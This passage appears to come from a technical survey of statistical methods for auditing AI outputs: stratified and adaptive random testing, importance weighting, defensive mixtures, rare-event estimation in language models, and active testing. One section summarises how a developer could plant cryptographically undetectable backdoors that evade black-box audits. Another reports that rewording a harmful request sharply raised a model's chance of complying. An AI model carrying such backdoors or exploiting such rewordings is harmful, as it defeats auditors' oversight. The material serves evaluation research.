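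Proportional allocation also keeps the rule of three valid. Chen and colleagues use an argument from *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998), which converts any partition design into a random test of an imaginary program with its own failure rate. After 400 clean labels, the rule bounds that imaginary rate at 0.75%. Under proportional allocation, the imaginary rate is at least as high as the true one, so the bound also covers the true rate. A tilted design can make the imaginary rate much lower than the true one, so the bound may be too low for the true rate.

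### Objections and replies

Chen and colleagues quote and answer several objections that Ntafos raised in 1998. One was that exact proportions are often impossible. With a budget of 400 labels, a stratum that makes up 0.1% of the pool should get 0.4 of a label. Chen and colleagues reply that an approximation is enough. The tester gives each stratum one test, then gives each further test to the stratum with the lowest sampling rate so far. This no longer guarantees a result at least as good as random testing, but in a simulation of near-proportional allocations, about 99% detected failures more often on average than random testing did.

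Ntafos also objected that the strategy makes partition testing imitate random testing, a weaker method, since random tests are already proportional on average. But random testing can miss a small stratum, while a partition design tests every stratum, so its chance of detection is at least the failure rate of its worst stratum. This guarantee is strong if one stratum fails on 90% of its inputs, but very weak in the two-tier pool, where the region's errors make up only 4% of the tier.

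The third complaint was about the number of tests required. In Ntafos's simulations, 3,900 additional tests raised the chance of detection from 93% to 99.95%, and the gap between the two methods was mostly small. Chen and colleagues answer that they never recommended running more tests, and that neither method can beat the other by much when both have a chance of detection close to 100%. Ntafos was right that the gain is usually small, but an auditor who has already drawn the strata gets it without running extra tests, and a disproportionate allocation can lose far more than 0.6 points.

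The theorem is about the least favourable set of failing inputs, but a tester who is uncertain which inputs fail can average over the possibilities instead. Gutjahr (1999) did this in *Partition testing vs. random testing* by treating each stratum's failure rate as a random variable. If these rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing can detect a failure up to k times as often as random testing, where k is the number of strata.

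A simple case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose one stratum holds nearly the whole pool and nineteen others are tiny. Each of the twenty independently has a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs, and otherwise never fails. Twenty random tests will almost certainly all land in the large stratum, so they detect a failure only if that stratum fails, which has a 1% chance. Running one test in each stratum detects a failure if any of the twenty fails, which has an 18% chance.

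Gutjahr's result supports giving rare kinds of input more than a proportional share of the labels. It assumes that a rare kind is as likely to be bad as a common one, which may be too cautious for AI systems, since they usually have fewer training examples of rare inputs. It also counts finding a failure as a full success, even in a tiny stratum. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) object to this scoring in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, because a method that is good at finding trivial faults can leave a program less reliable than one that finds serious faults less often. They compare methods by how often the program still fails in use after repairs, and find cases in which each approach wins. They measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, so a rare but deadly error would need separate treatment. Giving every stratum at least one label and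 dividing the rest in proportion is a sensible compromise when the auditor doesn't know which assumption is right.

Drawing strata also takes effort. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) imagine a method that tests each stratum exactly once, using a perfect partition in which a stratum's inputs either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the aim is to have sampled strata that together hold 90% of the inputs, this method is faster than random testing only if it takes less than 41 milliseconds per test. This limit matters much less in an AI audit, where most of the effort goes into labelling. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to judge an output, a second of computation to choose it adds almost nothing to the total time.

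### Spreading the tests apart

The theorem assumes nothing about how the failing inputs are arranged. Testers can do better if they assume that failures cluster, and they have good reason to assume this for numerical programs. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of control functions for nuclear reactors in which almost every fault caused failures in a single connected area of the input space.

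The shape of that area depends on the kind of mistake. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with fragments of code. A wrong formula that applies only when two numbers are both between 0 and 10 causes failures throughout a block. A condition that reads "at most 0" instead of "at most 1" causes failures along a strip. A wrong formula that applies only when both numbers are divisible by 4 causes failures at scattered points, where clustering is no help.

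When failures form a block or a strip, the inputs that work correctly are also contiguous, so an input close to one that has already passed will probably pass too. Adaptive random testing therefore chooses tests far from earlier ones. The tester picks the first input at random. For each later test, the tester generates a fixed number of new random candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest input already tested, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance.

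Chen, Kuo and colleagues report a trial on twelve numerical programs with planted errors. In most cases, adaptive random testing needed 30% to 50% fewer tests on average than random testing to reach the first failure. Three of the programs showed no significant improvement, and Chen and colleagues reported in 2001 that the failures in all three were scattered points.

### At most a factor of two

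Researchers have tried several other ways to spread tests evenly, such as forbidding new tests within a certain distance of old ones. The best methods all needed about half as many tests as random testing to find the first failure. Chen and Merkel (2008) explain this limit in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*. They imagine a tester who knows that there is one connected failure region and knows its exact size, shape and orientation, which is much more than anyone would know in practice. The tester doesn't know where the region is, so treats every position as equally likely. Even this tester cannot reduce the expected number of tests to the first failure by more than half. Chen, Kuo and colleagues add that the bound also holds for several connected regions.

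If a region has a mass of 0.4% and every input in it fails, random testing needs an average of 250 tests to reach the first failure. This is one divided by the failure rate, a standard result that *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) restates. If the tester knows the region's shape but not its location, a passing test can rule out at most one in 250 of its possible positions, because the region covers one part in 250 of the input space. The best plan is therefore a regular grid, spaced so that no two tests rule out the same position. One of the 250 grid points must lie in the region, and it is equally likely to come anywhere in the testing order, so the grid reaches the first failure after about 125 tests on average.

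The same reasoning limits the chance of detection with a fixed budget. After n tests it can be at most n/250:

| Tests | Random testing | Best possible with the shape known |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 20% |
| 100 | 33% | 40% |
| 250 | 63% | 100% |
| 400 | 80% | 100% |

Knowing the region's shape helps most when the budget is just large enough to cover the whole space, and very little when the region is so small that the tests can cover only a small fraction of the space. If the region's mass were 0.04%, 400 random tests would find it 15% of the time, and a perfect grid of 400 tests would find it 16% of the time.

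In the running example, the region is slightly larger but only 80% of its outputs are wrong. A perfect grid of 400 labels would put two in the region and detect it 96% of the time, the same figure as when the region filled exactly two strata. But those two labels can reveal at most two errors, and the auditor may need five to recognise a pattern. Uniform sampling has a 2.4% chance of finding five or more. Spreading the labels improves detection because it avoids sampling the same place repeatedly, but localisation requires several labels from the same place. An auditor who wants both has to start searching nearby after finding the first error.

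The bound doesn't apply to a tester who knows something about where the region is. A risk score that correctly narrows the region's location to a tenth of the pool can save much more than half the tests. Adaptive random testing avoids the risk of trusting a bad score, and Chen, Kuo and colleagues conclude that it is close to the limit of what a tester can achieve without information about location.

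### Distances between texts and images

These results come from programs that take numbers as input, where the distance between two inputs is obvious. For other kinds of input, someone has to define a distance. Chen, Kuo and colleagues say it should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail together. Without that information, adaptive random testing is just random testing with extra computation.

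For non-numerical inputs, they propose listing the categories that ought to affect the program's behaviour and using the number in which two inputs differ as the distance between them. Their example is an object recogniser with the categories colour (red, blue or green), shape, and size above or below one cubic metre. A light-red and a deep-red cube of the same size are then at distance zero, which is correct if the program treats all shades of red alike. But if an image classifier failed only on deep red, the method would give no reason to test a deep-red cube after a light-red one.

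For texts and images, the usual choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar lists. But this similarity mostly reflects content, and failures may depend on something else. In the fruit-harvest problem, for instance, an embedding would probably place the troublesome versions with 43 very close to the harmless ones with 44.

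Embeddings also have hundreds of dimensions, too many for the 400 labels in the running example to cover evenly. Even in ten dimensions, a grid with two positions along each axis has 1,024 points, more than twice the number of labels.

The theory also assumes that inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole space, so that a region's mass equals its volume, which isn't true of real pools. Suppose the failure region consists of 500 almost identical questions about the dose of one drug, which occupy practically a single point in the embedding. Once the auditor has labelled one of them, adaptive random testing steers away from the rest, and the labels go to garbled or eccentric inputs that lie far from everything else. Uniform sampling would have labelled two of the drug questions on average. For the same reason, a failure region of varied and unusual inputs would get more labels from adaptive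 random testing than from uniform sampling.

Proportional allocation avoids much of this risk. The auditor can cluster the pool by embedding, treat the clusters as strata and give each one labels in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues remark that proportional allocation is itself a form of adaptive random testing, because it spreads the tests evenly. The theorem guarantees a chance of detection at least as high as that of uniform sampling, apart from rounding, and the chance is higher if the embedding happens to group the failures together. The estimate of the average error rate also remains unbiased. Choosing the most distant candidates instead makes some outputs more likely to be sampled than others, by amounts that are hard to calculate, so the raw error rate in the sample can be far from the pool's true rate.

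In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) doubt that the method is useful even for ordinary programs. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults, and criticise earlier studies for using simulations or programs that failed unrealistically often. Calculating the distances between tests took so long that random testing usually did better. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. With a small fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure.

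The objection about running time matters little in an AI audit, because choosing 400 outputs with ten candidates each takes about 800,000 distance calculations, which a computer does in seconds. The small improvement at a fixed budget is a more serious objection. It is consistent with the bound, which shows that almost no gain is possible when failures are rare relative to the budget.

In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) rejected the study's evidence because the faults were planted. His group tests only real software containing programmers' own mistakes, and he wrote that he would continue to disbelieve any lesson drawn from planted faults. But the twelve programs on which adaptive random testing looked good also had planted faults, so his objection also weakens the evidence in favor of that method.

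Some recent work has applied the idea to AI systems. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2023) measured the diversity of sets of test images using features extracted by a neural network. More diverse sets tended to reveal more distinct kinds of fault in image classifiers, and diversity was a better guide than measures of how much of the network a test set activates. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) used distances between strings of text to choose test inputs for prompt templates, and found failures with fewer tests. These results suggest that ordinary distances carry some information about where AI systems fail, but they don't establish that the distances will separate any particular failure region from its surroundings.

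### Failures that someone has hidden

Everything so far assumed that nobody had arranged the failures to escape the audit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that a dishonest developer can arrange exactly that. The developer trains a classifier that behaves normally but contains a backdoor. Anyone who holds a secret key can alter almost any input slightly and so change the classifier's answer. Without the key, no efficient procedure that only submits inputs and reads the answers can find a single input on which this classifier differs from an honest one. ("Efficient" excludes methods such as trying every possible key, which would take astronomically long.)

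The construction uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The altered input contains a signature, and the backdoored model gives the wrong answer only if it finds that the signature is valid. An auditor who could find such an input without the signing key could also forge signatures, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a backdoor can remain undetectable even when the auditor can inspect the model's internal numbers.

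Neither guarantee helps here. Proportional allocation still does at least as well as random testing, but both have practically no chance of finding an error, because a randomly chosen input almost never carries a valid signature. Spreading the tests apart also fails, because the inputs near a signed one are unsigned, and the model handles those correctly.

An audit of existing outputs has one small advantage, since someone may already have used the backdoor. Any outputs it produced are in the pool, and a person who labels one will see that it is wrong, so the ordinary detection formula applies. If the attacker used the backdoor on five of the 100,000 outputs, 400 uniform labels would include at least one of those five about 2% of the time, and the auditor could not tell it from an ordinary mistake.

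## Importance weighting: drawing inputs unevenly and correcting for it

An auditor who sorts outputs into two tiers loses most of the detail in their individual risk scores. Importance weighting keeps that detail by giving each output its own chance of entering the sample, then correcting the estimate for the uneven draw. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces the method's use for estimating small probabilities to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

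The correction rests on an identity. Let p(x) be the chance that a uniform draw picks output x, which is 1 in 100,000 in the running example, and let q(x) be the chance under the auditor's own draw. The loss is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, so

average error rate = sum over the pool of p(x) × loss(x) = sum over the pool of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × loss(x)

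The last sum is what the auditor gets on average by drawing outputs with probabilities q and multiplying each loss by p/q, the importance weight. With n labels,

estimate = (1/n) × sum over the labels of [p(x)/q(x)] × loss(x)

If the auditor was twice as likely to draw an output as under uniform sampling, that output's loss counts half as much. The estimate is unbiased as long as the auditor has a nonzero chance of drawing each output that could be wrong, just as a stratified audit needs some labels in every stratum.

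### The draw with the least variance

The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies from one audit to the next:

variance = (1/n) × [sum over the pool of p(x)² × (mean squared loss of x) / q(x) − (average error rate)²]

The mean squared loss averages over the possible verdicts on x because the auditor doesn't know the verdict before getting the label. The sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) times the root mean squared loss. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the squared loss equals the loss, so the root mean squared loss is the square root of the chance of error. So an output with a 64% chance of error should come up eight times as often as one with a 1% chance. Neyman allocation applies nearly the same rule to whole strata.

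*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) gives a different rule, drawing inputs in proportion to their expected loss. The two rules agree when the auditor already knows the loss on every output. The auditor would then draw only wrong outputs, and every weighted loss would equal the true error rate, so a single label would give that rate exactly. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for two related estimators, including LURE, which active testing uses. In practice, auditors have only probabilities of error, so they cannot draw only wrong outputs, and the two rules differ.

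Suppose the score in the running example correctly gives an 80% chance of error inside the failure region and 1% outside. The square-root rule then draws each output in the region about nine times as often as any other. That puts about 17 of the 400 labels in the region and lowers the standard error from 0.59 points under uniform sampling to 0.52. Drawing by expected loss puts about 115 labels there but leaves the standard error at 0.59 points. It matches uniform sampling whenever verdicts are right-or-wrong and the probabilities are accurate, because the extra labels on likely errors reduce precision as much as they increase it. Those labels do help with localisation, since they would turn up about 92 errors from the region, but the 14 or so that the square-root rule would turn up are already plenty.

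Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, worked out the optimal draw for testing a trained model. They divide the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by n, which makes the weights add up to 1. The best draw is then proportional to p(x) times the root mean squared difference between the loss and the average error rate R. For right-or-wrong verdicts, that is

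q(x) proportional to p(x) × square root of [(1 − 2R) × (chance of error) + R²]

The R² matters for outputs whose chance of error the model estimates at zero. The plain rule never draws these outputs. The normalised rule does, though when R is 1.4%, it draws each one only about a seventh as often as an output with an estimated 1% chance of error.

Nobody knows the true chance of error on each input, so Sawade and colleagues used the model's confidence instead. They trained a spam filter on emails received up to February 2008 and tested it on later ones, where its error rate was 2.45%. Over 1,000 repetitions, labeling 70 emails drawn using the model's confidence estimated the error rate about as accurately as labeling 200 drawn uniformly. This reduction in labels is much larger than in the running example, where most errors are spread evenly across inputs and no score can predict where they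 occur.

Normalising can make estimates less accurate when errors are rare. Hesterberg compared the two estimators on a 1% probability, using 40 draws aimed at the rare event. The plain estimator's mean squared error was 36 times smaller than with ordinary sampling, but the normalised estimator did worse than ordinary sampling because it was too sensitive to the weights of draws outside the rare event. Hesterberg recommends the plain estimator for small probabilities. In the running example, the normalised estimator would still have a standard error of 0.14 points even with perfect knowledge of every verdict. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) describes this kind of limit as one that no improvement in the draw can remove, and proposes a different estimation method to avoid it.

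### When the score is wrong about the region

Now suppose that the region consists of confident errors. The score puts the chance of error at 0.01% inside the region and 1% elsewhere. The square-root rule then draws region outputs at about a tenth of their uniform rate. (Drawing by expected loss would be less forgiving and make it about a hundredth.)

Each draw now has a 0.04% chance of hitting an error from the region, so an auditor who labels 400 draws finds none of these errors about 85% of the time (0.9996^400). The estimated error rate in those audits averages about 1.0% instead of 1.4%. In the other 15%, the auditor finds at least one error from the region. Each such error has a weight of 10 and adds 10/400, or 2.5 points, so finding one raises the estimate to about 3.5%.

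The estimate is still unbiased, because an audit finds 0.16 region errors on average, and 0.16 × 2.5 gives the missing 0.4 points. But an auditor runs only one audit, and about two in three audits come out below the true rate, compared with about half under uniform sampling.

An auditor can't detect this from the labels. When an audit misses the region's errors, the standard error calculated from the sample is typically about 0.50 points, while the true figure is 1.11. Uniform sampling's standard error is 0.59, so an auditor who compared the two designs by their reported standard errors would pick the worse one. Statisticians often check that the weights average about 1, but that wouldn't usually expose the problem here, because the weights usually average 0.995.

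With 400 labels, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0% to 2%, and it contains the true rate only because it is so wide. A larger budget can narrow the interval until it excludes the true rate. If the auditor has 4,000 labels but draws outputs from the region at a hundredth of the rate under uniform sampling, the chance of missing every region error is again 85%. The typical estimate is then 1.0%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.3%.

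Sawade and colleagues had this problem with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to be overconfident. It got several test items wrong with extreme confidence. Their method rarely drew those items, so uniform sampling gave the better estimate. They also point out that small samples often contain no errors. The calculated variance is then zero, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point at an error rate of zero.

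An auditor can try to improve the score as labels come in, but *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) warns that badly calibrated early weights can persist and greatly increase the variance.

### Keeping a share of the draws uniform

Hesterberg's remedy is to make a fixed share of the draws, λ, from the original distribution and use the score for the rest:

q(x) = λ × p(x) + (1 − λ) × (chance of x under the score)

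Hesterberg calls this a defensive mixture. Since q(x) is always at least λ × p(x), no weight exceeds 1/λ. In large samples, the variance of the normalised estimator is also at most 1/λ times that of uniform sampling, however bad the score is.

If half the draws are uniform, weights stay below 2. In the running example, the auditor then draws outputs from the region at 55% of their uniform rate, and the chance of detection rises from about 15% to about 59%. The table uses the plain estimator and compares a score that underrates the region, as above, with one that gives the correct error probabilities.

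| Share of uniform draws | Limit on the weights | Detection, region underrated | Standard error, region underrated | Standard error, score correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 15% | 1.11 points | 0.52 points |
| 10% | 10 | 26% | 0.88 points | 0.52 points |
| 25% | 4 | 41% | 0.74 points | 0.52 points |
| 50% | 2 | 59% | 0.65 points | 0.52 points |
| 100% | 1 | 80% | 0.59 points | 0.59 points |

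The last column is the best argument for a large uniform share. Replacing half of the score's draws with uniform ones barely reduces precision if the score is right, and prevents most of the damage if it is wrong. Localisation suffers a little more. With a correct score, the expected number of region errors falls from about 14 to about 8, and the chance of at least five falls from nearly 100% to 88%.

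Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and favours the upper end when the score is doubtful or the auditor wants to estimate several quantities from the same sample. In the 40-draw test, a λ of 0.5 roughly doubled the plain estimator's mean squared error compared with no uniform draws, but the error was still 19 times smaller than with ordinary sampling. *Importance sampling based active learning for parametric seismic fragility curve estimation* (2021) uses the same device in engineering to estimate the chance that a structure fails in an earthquake, where the best way to draw samples depends on the quantity being estimated.

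An auditor with several rival scores can mix the draws based on each score with the uniform draw. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes how Owen and Zhou (2000) combined such a mixture with control variates, which are quantities whose true averages are known and can be used to correct part of the sampling error. The variance then stays within a fixed multiple of the best draw's variance, even if the auditor doesn't know which draw is best. Equal shares give the strongest worst-case guarantee, but He and Owen consider them too cautious when there are many draws to mix.

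The uniform draws also make it possible to use the rule of three, which is unreliable for uneven draws. If all 400 labels show no errors and 200 of them came from uniform draws, applying the rule to those 200 gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate.

A defensive mixture doesn't reliably find a region that the score underrates, though. It detects the region 59% of the time, compared with 80% for plain uniform sampling, and its chance of collecting five errors from the region is about 0.2%. The mixture mainly limits how much a bad score can harm the estimate.

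### Rare crashes

Importance weighting saves far more when failures are much rarer than 1%. The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), in which Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around an automated vehicle to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, at selected moments and with known probabilities. Almost all driving is uneventful and gives a neural network no information about crashes, so they discarded more than 99% of the time steps and trained only on the critical ones. They then weighted each crash according to how likely the same traffic would have been in ordinary driving.

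In ordinary simulated traffic on a two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million tests, each 400 metres long. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests. In the trained traffic, crashes were about 20,000 times as common, and 91,000 tests were enough on average. With a real car surrounded by virtual traffic, the same precision took 156 tests on one test track and 117 on another, where ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

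In one version of the training, Feng and colleagues collected data with the same driving policy that they were improving. The resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, an apparent sign of progress. They could detect the error because they had also run 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. Their traffic varied only in road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so the estimates do not cover crashes caused by, for example, bad weather.

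Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the usual checks can miss such an underestimate. In their theorem, the input is a number from a standard bell curve, and the system fails if the number is too high or too low. The tester knows only about the high failures and centres the draw on them. For example, suppose the system fails above 3 or below −2. The true failure rate is about 2.4%, nearly all of it from the low side. If the tester draws from a bell curve centred on 3, numbers below −2 will almost never appear. After 1,000 draws, the tester will typically report a failure rate of 0.135%, about eighteen times too low, with a standard error of only 6% of that figure.

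Finding more failures of the known kind makes the result look more trustworthy without making it more accurate. Arief and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure instead. They train a classifier to mark out a set of inputs that contains every failure, then estimate the probability that an input falls in that set. If the classifier is poor, the set is too large and the bound is loose, but still valid.

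The guarantee requires that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails, just as a car that cannot stop in time at one speed cannot stop in time at a higher one. An earlier version, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), also assumes that inputs follow bell curves. Neither condition has an obvious counterpart in text. The fruit-harvest problem violates the first condition even with numbers, because failures occur at 43 but not at 44.

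### Rare behaviour in language models

A language model that answers billions of requests will show behaviours too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured how well different methods estimate the probability of such behaviours. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens (words or word fragments) that the model produced next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They determined the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs per combination, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

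Two methods used importance sampling, changing the inputs to make the target token more likely and then correcting for the change with weights. Two others recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare case, without looking for an input that produced the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it depends on finding at least one input that triggers the behaviour. If that is hard, the estimate will probably be zero. Estimates of zero were common enough that Wu and Hilton adjusted all the results with a fitted formula before scoring them.

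They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Searching for an input that yields a chosen hash is hopeless, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Planted backdoors pose the same obstacle to a search, which is one reason to keep working on extrapolation. But the better of the two extrapolation methods splits the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the estimates can be biased.

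Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from test queries. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score of the worst query expected in a much larger deployment.

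The method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all tests of the worst query, its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This is an advantage when underestimates are the dangerous mistake. However, the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and only ten queries determine the line it uses to forecast. Suppose a failure region makes up 0.01% of queries. A test set of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 90,000 would contain about nine. If the other test queries give no hint of the region, the forecast can't account for it.

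Other researchers fix the prompt and ask how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer.

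To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, they shifted the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. They also mixed the original model with the altered one word by word. An answer's weight is the product of its words' weights, so with an equal mix at each word, the weight of a 100-word answer can in principle reach 2 to the power of 100, while an equal mix of whole answers would keep it below 2.

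The comparison with direct sampling left out requests for which 10,000 direct answers included none that were harmful, and an underestimate would be hardest to notice for those requests. Another language model judged the answers, which makes thousands of labels affordable but adds the judge's mistakes. Even 500 human labels per request would be too expensive for most audits.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied even rarer events. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. They checked the results on more than 300 events in two fairly small models, against independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling,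 including training. In the smaller model, 128 answers per estimate then put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average.

Yang and colleagues warn that training can concentrate on the easiest ways to produce the event and make the others even less likely. In their toy example, most samples missed the neglected part of the event, so the measured spread of the weights was far too small. They conclude that coverage of unobserved paths cannot be verified from the observed weights.

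Methods that don't use a retrained copy still need some guide to the event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as still at an early stage, uses a method that moves step by step from one output to a slightly different one. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards half-finished answers whose internal signals suggest the event may follow, so a failure that starts out looking harmless would get little of that effort.

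An accurate estimate for one prompt can also be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in 8 million. The estimate rose to 28% when the question was reworded to ask for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

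## Active testing: letting a surrogate model choose what to label

A risk score fixed before the audit cannot improve as the labels come in. Active testing replaces it with a surrogate model, which predicts the correct answer to each input and can learn from new labels. The auditor repeats five steps until the budget runs out:

1. Train the surrogate on the labels so far, or show an existing model a few labelled examples.
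2. Give every unlabelled output an acquisition score, which is the average loss that the tested model's answer would incur if the surrogate's probabilities were right.
3. Draw one output at random, with chances proportional to the scores.
4. Label it.
5. Record its loss, with a weight that corrects for the uneven draw.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, an output's score is the probability that the surrogate assigns to all answers other than the tested model's. Suppose the tested model's answer for a drug's maximum daily dose is 4 grams. If the surrogate assigns that answer a probability of 90%, the output scores 0.1. If the surrogate assigns it 20%, the output scores 0.8 and the auditor is eight times as likely to draw it. The auditor has to draw at random, because weighting works only if every output has some chance of selection.

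Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed active testing in 2021. Sawade and colleagues had used the tested model's own confidence to choose what to label, but by definition that confidence doesn't flag confident errors. A separate surrogate model can help find them if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

### The LURE weights

The weights are harder to get right than in ordinary importance sampling, because the auditor never labels an output twice and the scores may change after every label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth solved this problem in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE).

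At any step, the auditor knows the losses on the outputs labelled so far and has to estimate the total loss on the rest. One more draw is enough for an unbiased estimate: take the loss on the new output and divide it by the chance of drawing that output. Adding the known losses and dividing by the pool size then gives an unbiased estimate of the average error rate. Every step produces one such estimate, however the scores have changed, and LURE averages them. It counts later steps slightly more, since they rest on more known losses. Collecting the terms for each label gives

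estimate = (1/M) × sum over the labels of v × loss

v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the budget, m is the label's position in the labelling order, and q is the chance of drawing that output at that step. Under uniform sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1), so the second bracket is zero and every weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the budget, v is close to 1/(N × q), the ordinary importance weight. The running example has 250 outputs for every label, so LURE would behave almost exactly like the weighted estimates already described, and a bad score would harm its estimate just as much.

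### Filling in the missing labels

Kossen and colleagues took a different approach in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. Their estimator is the surrogate's expected loss averaged over the whole pool:

estimate = (1/N) × sum over the pool of the expected loss under the surrogate

The labels affect this formula only by training the surrogate. The auditor therefore picks outputs whose labels will improve the surrogate, favouring those where more data could reduce its uncertainty and where the answer matters to the estimate. The formula uses no weights, so no single label can badly distort the estimate, and the auditor can always label the highest-scoring output next.

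However, the surrogate's mistakes affect the estimate. Suppose the surrogate confidently repeats every error in the running example's failure region but is otherwise accurate. The estimate is then about 1.0% instead of 1.4%, and stays there until the auditor labels enough of the region to correct the surrogate. Most LURE audits with the same surrogate would also give about 1.0%, as most weighted audits did with the misleading risk score.

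In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues created a failure region by training a classifier of handwritten digits on data without any 7s, then testing it on images that included them. The classifier had practically no chance of recognising a 7, and about a tenth of the digits in the usual test collection are 7s, so the region is very easy to find. Twenty labels chosen uniformly at random have an 88% chance of including a 7, and a surrogate that retrains during the audit can learn from the first few. The region in the running example has a twentieth of that mass, so it gives a surrogate much less to learn from.

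### Results on language models

Retraining the surrogate after every label is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, then left the surrogate unchanged. They tested Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Four of the five tasks involved classifying short texts: film reviews as positive or negative, sentences as subjective or objective, financial news by its tone, and forum posts as hateful or not. The fifth was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They estimated the models' average log loss, which is large when a model gives the correct answer a low probability.

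On the four classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, LURE reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. Squared error under uniform sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so matching that reduction would take almost 50% more uniformly sampled labels. The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter one.

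The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the surrogates were less accurate. When the tested model was the large Llama with examples in its prompt, the two Llama surrogates gave squared errors 30% and 40% higher than uniform sampling did at 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues call such failures graceful. That is fair for the weakest surrogates, whose results stayed close to those of uniform sampling.

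Active testing did worst on the film reviews. With the large Llama as both surrogate and tested model, its squared error was 1.1 times that of uniform sampling at 50 labels and 3.4 times at 400. To find out why, Berrada and colleagues examined the reviews where the tested model's loss was highest. The reference label was wrong for 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss and 67% of the top 136. After they removed those 136 from the pool of 10,000, active testing worked again.

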